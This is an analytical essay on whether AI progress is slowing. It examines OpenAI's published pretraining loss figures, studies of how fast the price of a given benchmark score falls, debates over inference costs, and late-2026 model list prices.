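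A shortage of data is the most concrete reason to expect falling returns. The Chinchilla formula requires data to grow with model size, and a developer would need 133 trillion tokens for the last row of the earlier table, almost nine times the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. If a developer has only 15 trillion, the part of the loss caused by limited data stays at 0.084, and even an infinitely large model would only about match the total loss in that row. Text also varies in quality, and a company that has already used the available books may have to add online comments, though a model probably learns less per token from them.

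Developers can repeat data, pay for new data or have models write it, but the formula doesn't measure how well these work. Post-training may also run short of reinforcement learning tasks, since someone has to build them. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly in any case, needing roughly 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that this ratio is based on little data and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

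### Does a gap between metric and goal leave room for progress?

People who compare AI with processors and aircraft sometimes conclude from the history of those technologies that a limit on a metric is not necessarily a limit on what AI can do. Every metric eventually reaches a limit. Test scores, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent, test questions leak into training data, and some answer keys contain errors. But developers are ultimately trying to build systems that people find useful, and no single metric captures usefulness. When one approach reaches its limit, they can work on something the limit does not affect. Chipmakers kept improving other attributes when one measure of progress stalled, and AI developers have already turned to step-by-step reasoning, synthetic training data and mixtures of experts.

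The argument correctly shows that a technology can keep improving after one measure of it stops rising. Someone who watched only clock rate in 2006 would have wrongly concluded that processors had stopped improving. But the argument gives no reason to think that other routes to improvement will be as good as the old one. After 2004, single-core processor performance grew much more slowly than before, and extra cores did not help every program. Someone still has to find an alternative route, and it may cost more or help only some users.

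### OpenAI's record of its own loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Developers normally treat such figures as trade secrets, and no comparable ones are available from other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

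OpenAI measured every model on the same snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of training. It reports *log-perplexity*, which is the average loss per token. Assuming natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of L means that the model's probabilities for the correct next token had a geometric mean of e^(−L).

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|
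| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Upper limit for the newest models | 0.80 | 45% |
| Model that began solving long-standing math problems | 0.76 | 47% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

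The slower line supports the critics more than most people who responded to the data acknowledged. It implies a total fall of 0.07 to 0.09 over the three to four years before February 2026. GPT-4 was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5 in March 2023, so nearly all of that improvement had come by then. A straight line can obscure a single model that did much better, and GPT-4.5 may have been one. But people who said in 2024 and 2025 that pre-training at OpenAI had slowed seem to have been right, even though most of them couldn't have known it.

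The claims were wrong if they meant that progress could not speed up again. In the nine months after February 2026, the steeper line falls by about 0.12, more than in the previous three years together. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pre-training was still producing gains. The metric that companies had neglected began to move faster once post-training became expensive and new data centers opened, which is also roughly what we would expect if they had redirected their effort.

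OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date instead of compute, so it does not directly test the scaling law. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI systems automating the work. If research produced most of the acceleration, OpenAI found better ways to train, and the returns to adding chips alone may be as low as the critics thought. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suspected that better use of compute was a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

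The size of the change is also open to doubt. The fit covers at most 13 models, and only some of them come after the bend. Newer models may have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's, which would lower their loss on this test more than it improved them elsewhere. Models that split text into longer tokens have a harder prediction to make at each step, so the figures are comparable only if OpenAI corrected for changes in how its models split text. Outsiders cannot check any of this without the test set.

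Pachocki had a reason to publish the figures, because he wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, set partly by perplexity, until they can monitor their models better. A steep recent fall in perplexity makes that agreement more urgent and makes OpenAI's research look impressive. But the figures also reveal OpenAI's position to competitors and show several years of slow progress that it had not admitted at the time.

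### What lower loss has been worth

Some of the benefits of lower loss have been large and hard to foresee. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year with limited success. After an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began answering long-standing questions one after another. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that by the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Claude then helped cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. AI became much more capable within two years of 2024, despite whatever had slowed down that year.

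But lower loss does not guarantee a better product. Mowshowitz, who kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in November 2026, had "the intelligence, but took steps back on many forms of usefulness". This is one user's experience, but it illustrates why a laboratory's loss figures cannot show whether customers are better off.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same point with data from inside the companies. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a person. Forecasters have extended its results using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Naam compared these projections with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that the systems handled much shorter tasks in real work than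 the projections implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected. Naam considers current capabilities impressive and argues that benchmarks exaggerate progress, not that progress has stopped.

Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 is difficult to check. The sharp fall in loss and OpenAI's reference to compute investment both make the forecast more likely to be right. But better methods also reduce loss, so nobody can calculate the size of a training run from OpenAI's figures. The calculation would require information about the number of chips and how long they ran, like the leaked details that made it possible to estimate GPT-4's compute. In 2025, Josh You did not expect any company to complete a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. A run of that size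 would use about four times tmychow's estimate for GPT-4.5.

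## AI benchmark scores and the price of achieving them

Benchmark records can lead people to overestimate AI, because a developer can raise a score by spending more on inference. OpenAI's launch chart for o1, its first reasoning model, included scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI, the chart shows the model's score rising from about 20 percent to about 80 percent with roughly 100 times as much inference. OpenAI later spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles.

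A record score is a headline metric, but it does not show on its own whether better technology or higher spending produced it. Customers care about what it costs to complete a task.

### The cost of a completed task

Suppose each attempt at a task costs c and succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent, meaning that a failure does not change the odds on the next try, a user who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average. Therefore

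cost per completed task = c / p

The cost of an attempt is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. The table compares three hypothetical models. In the last column, the user also pays someone $5 to check each attempt, so the formula becomes (c + 5)/p.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task | With $5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.20 | 5% | $4.00 | $104.00 |
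| Middle | $1.00 | 50% | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Record-setting | $4.00 | 80% | $5.00 | $11.25 |

The cheap model costs a fifth as much as the middle model per attempt, but twice as much per completed task. The record-setting model costs the most if a computer can check answers for free, and the least if a person has to check them.

Repeated attempts at a task are rarely fully independent. A score of 50 percent could mean that a model has even odds on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, retrying wastes money. Most models are probably somewhere in between, so dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate (c/p) underestimates the cost of solving the hardest tasks.

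### How fast the price of a given score falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly a fixed level of benchmark performance gets cheaper. They collected token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares AI models, and used the lowest price any provider charged for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering.

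Their equation is

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time + error

where logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which allows for scores being unable to go below 0 or above 100 percent. β₂ measures how fast the cost changes at a given score. The main estimates use only *best-value* models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year.

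| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90% range | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME (practice version) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | – | 1.6 |

The researchers summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The range for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that it includes a price increase. The estimates use only best-value models, which makes sense for a buyer who shops around but probably raises the estimates by excluding releases that improved neither score nor cost. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

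Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although this estimate rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Records can cost more even as inference gets cheaper. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the last.

Higher spending also statistically explains some of the rise in scores. Among best-value models, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. This correlation does not prove that spending caused the improvement, but the o1 chart is direct evidence that more spending can raise scores.

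### Separating algorithms from hardware and competition

Prices can fall because models and software improve, chips get cheaper, or sellers accept lower margins. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of serving it. On the two benchmarks with enough data, prices for the best-value open-weight models fell by factors of 4.6 and 4.7 a year.

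The paper then adjusts for cheaper hardware. Chips of a given performance get about 30 percent cheaper each year, a 1.43-fold improvement (1/0.7). Dividing the total annual fall of 4.6 times by 1.43 leaves 3.2, so the paper attributes a fall of about threefold a year to algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data, distillation and mixtures of experts.

The remaining difference between open-weight models and the whole best-value group roughly indicates the effect of competition. It is a factor of 2.5 on AIME (11.7/4.7) but only 1.15 on GPQA-Diamond (5.3/4.6).

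The threefold estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone. Companies that host open-weight models may also have cut their margins as more competitors entered the market, so competition may account for some of the threefold gain.

### Why price per token gives different answers

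Epoch AI had earlier reported much faster declines. It tracked the price per token of models that reached a fixed score and found that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year.

Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a reasoning model writes 5 times as many, the bill only halves. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower. Their data also start later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. In February 2026, Epoch AI agreed that its per-token figures were not ideal evidence, partly because they did not account for reasoning models and because developers may have trained models toward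 the benchmarks.

Price per token can also hide progress. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold, which implies that the price per token almost tripled. An observer tracking only token prices would have seen a large increase, even though the same result was getting cheaper at a rate of about fivefold a year.

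### Zhu's price index

A price that falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year declines by 80 to 90 percent a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent range of 10 to 59 percent. Zhu regressed price on capability and month, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores.

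A matched-model index of the same market fell only 7 percent a year. As with Intel's chips, new models arrived at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, while old models' prices barely moved. The average list price rose slightly, so the entire quality-adjusted decline came from better models. Half of that decline occurred in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

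The price decline Zhu finds is slower partly because his index covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates cover the best deals, and partly because the periods differ. His regression also values capability at what sellers charge for it, which likely slows the decline further. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, and a model one standard deviation better typically cost about 75 percent more. When sellers charge so little for extra capability, the regression counts a much better model as a modest price cut. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's chip index had the opposite problem.

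The result also depends on which benchmarks define capability. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones may have leaked into training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated price decline. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and those gaps can change even when the ranking doesn't. Across his main alternatives, prices fell by 29 to 59 percent a year.

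Zhu warns that his data cannot show whether the price per completed task is rising or falling. One version of the calculation estimates that it rises 36 percent a year, another that it more than doubles, and a third that it falls 38 percent, and all three uncertainty ranges include no change. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. He included a per-task result in the first version of his paper, in August 2026, but withdrew it in November.

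Zhu, Emberson and Roodman's "The plunging price of thought" (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on the cheapest model and settings available at each time. A separate set of per-task data covers only 14 of the 87 models on the paper's cost frontier, too few to test that estimate.

### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of inference

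Toby Ord thinks much recent progress depends on spending more on inference. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but the longer output adds to the cost of every task the model does.

Ord bases his estimate of how poorly reinforcement learning scales on the o1 chart. A 100-fold increase in inference raised the AIME score by about 60 percentage points, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised it by about 33. Reinforcement learning would therefore need roughly two 100-fold increases, or a factor of 10,000, to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference. He found broadly similar results in the training curve for o3 and in comparisons of o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* he asks whether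 AI agents that can do longer tasks are also becoming more expensive to run.

Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often require longer outputs, but doubts that these tasks will stay expensive. Developers can distill large models into cheaper ones, train models to reason more concisely and serve them more efficiently, and chips are improving. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI cautions that the decline could slow, that a capable general agent may require a minimum model size, and that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

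Whether this answers Ord depends on whether a customer's needs change. Suppose the record-holding model costs $100 per task, and each year the cost of the record triples while the cost of any fixed level of performance falls to a fifth.

| Customer wants | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's record performance | $100 | $20 | $4 |
| The latest record performance | $100 | $300 | $900 |
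| The previous year's record performance | – | $20 | $60 |

Epoch AI's reply works well for a customer with a fixed need, who soon pays very little. But Ord's concern remains valid for anyone who has to keep up with the frontier. A customer who always wants the previous year's best performance pays three times more each year, because each new record starts at a higher cost.

A higher cost per task does not always mean worse value. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more compute because it is doing a larger task. If an AI system completes an eight-hour task instead of a one-hour task at eight times the cost, the price per hour of work is unchanged. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3 percent as much as a person on tasks long enough that the models succeed only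 half the time, and that this share has not risen. If the 3 percent is the cost of one attempt, independent retries would raise it to only 6 percent per completed task.

That argument does not apply to Gundlach and colleagues' finding that record scores became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Their benchmark questions stayed the same, so developers were spending more on the same tasks to get higher scores.

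### Price cuts that come from competition

In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 percent, to $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had until then been much cheaper at similar performance. OpenAI was still selling the same model, so it may have found a less expensive way to serve o3, accepted a lower margin, or both. Aizcorbe and her co-authors found in Intel's case that a change in margins can look like a change in technology.

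OpenAI did give a technical reason for a later price cut. In September 2026, it priced GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional rate of GPT-5.6 Sol and credited "improvements in caching and inference", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing OpenAI's costs.

In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of scoring 40 to 60 percent on GPQA-Diamond dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open-weight ones, which is some evidence that competition contributed to the drop. An earlier analysis, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, found a similar irregularity around May 2024 and suggested that cheap open models had forced other developers to cut prices.

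Market conditions can also push prices up. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of computing capacity would raise the price of the best models even as developers found more efficient ways to serve them.

### List prices in late 2026

Prices are per million tokens. They come from OpenAI's September price list, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and, for Sol, Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Cached input is text the model has already processed in an earlier request. The last two columns show Artificial Analysis results that Mynavi News reported in November for each model at its highest reasoning setting.

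| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | about 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 62 | $4.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | 57 | $1.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | 65 | – |

The cost of scoring about 57 on the index fell 84 percent in under three months, from $6.24 per task with GPT-6 Astra to $1.01 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol's input and output tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, which alone would have cut the cost to $1.25 per task. Fewer tokens and cheaper cached input probably explain the rest. These costs are per task attempted, and dividing them by the index score would not give a cost per completed task because the index is not a simple success rate.

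GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same input and output prices but can cost very different amounts to use. OpenAI claims that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. If so, Fable 5.2 must have used far more tokens, since its cached input is cheaper than Astra's. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh". Fable 5.2's score also left out nine of the 122 tasks because a fallback model had handled them. A customer might get most of Fable 5.2's performance for much less at a lower setting.

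OpenAI and Anthropic advertise their models differently. OpenAI emphasizes cost per task and says on its launch page that it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish work "in fewer tokens with fewer retries." Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 compares scores at the highest available settings without listing costs beside them. On that page, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, against 32.4 percent for Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50 per million tokens. Fable 5.2's lower token prices make real progress likely, but a reader cannot tell how much of the gain came from using more tokens.

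List prices also differ from what many customers pay. Zhu notes that large buyers negotiate private discounts, and that if those discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than his index.

### Reading scores and costs together

When the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls, customers who need that level of performance are better off, whatever the reason. A price cut on an unchanged model is weak evidence that the technology improved, because the seller may only have reduced its margin. A fall in the number of tokens needed, or in what competing companies charge to run open-weight models, is stronger evidence. The cheaper model should also do as well on new questions, since a model trained toward a benchmark can match an expensive one on that benchmark and do worse elsewhere.

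When a new model scores higher but also costs more to run, it is useful to compare it with the older model on the same budget. The new model improves the trade-off between score and cost only if the older one would not have scored as high with more reasoning or more attempts. Otherwise, the developer has only spent more to get a higher score. Developers could make this easy to check by publishing scores at several levels of spending.

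A customer may still have no reason to buy the better model. In the earlier example with free checking, a completed task cost $5 with the record-setting model and $2 with the middle model. But retries don't help with a task that the middle model never completes, and the record-setting model is then a good buy if it costs less than paying a person.
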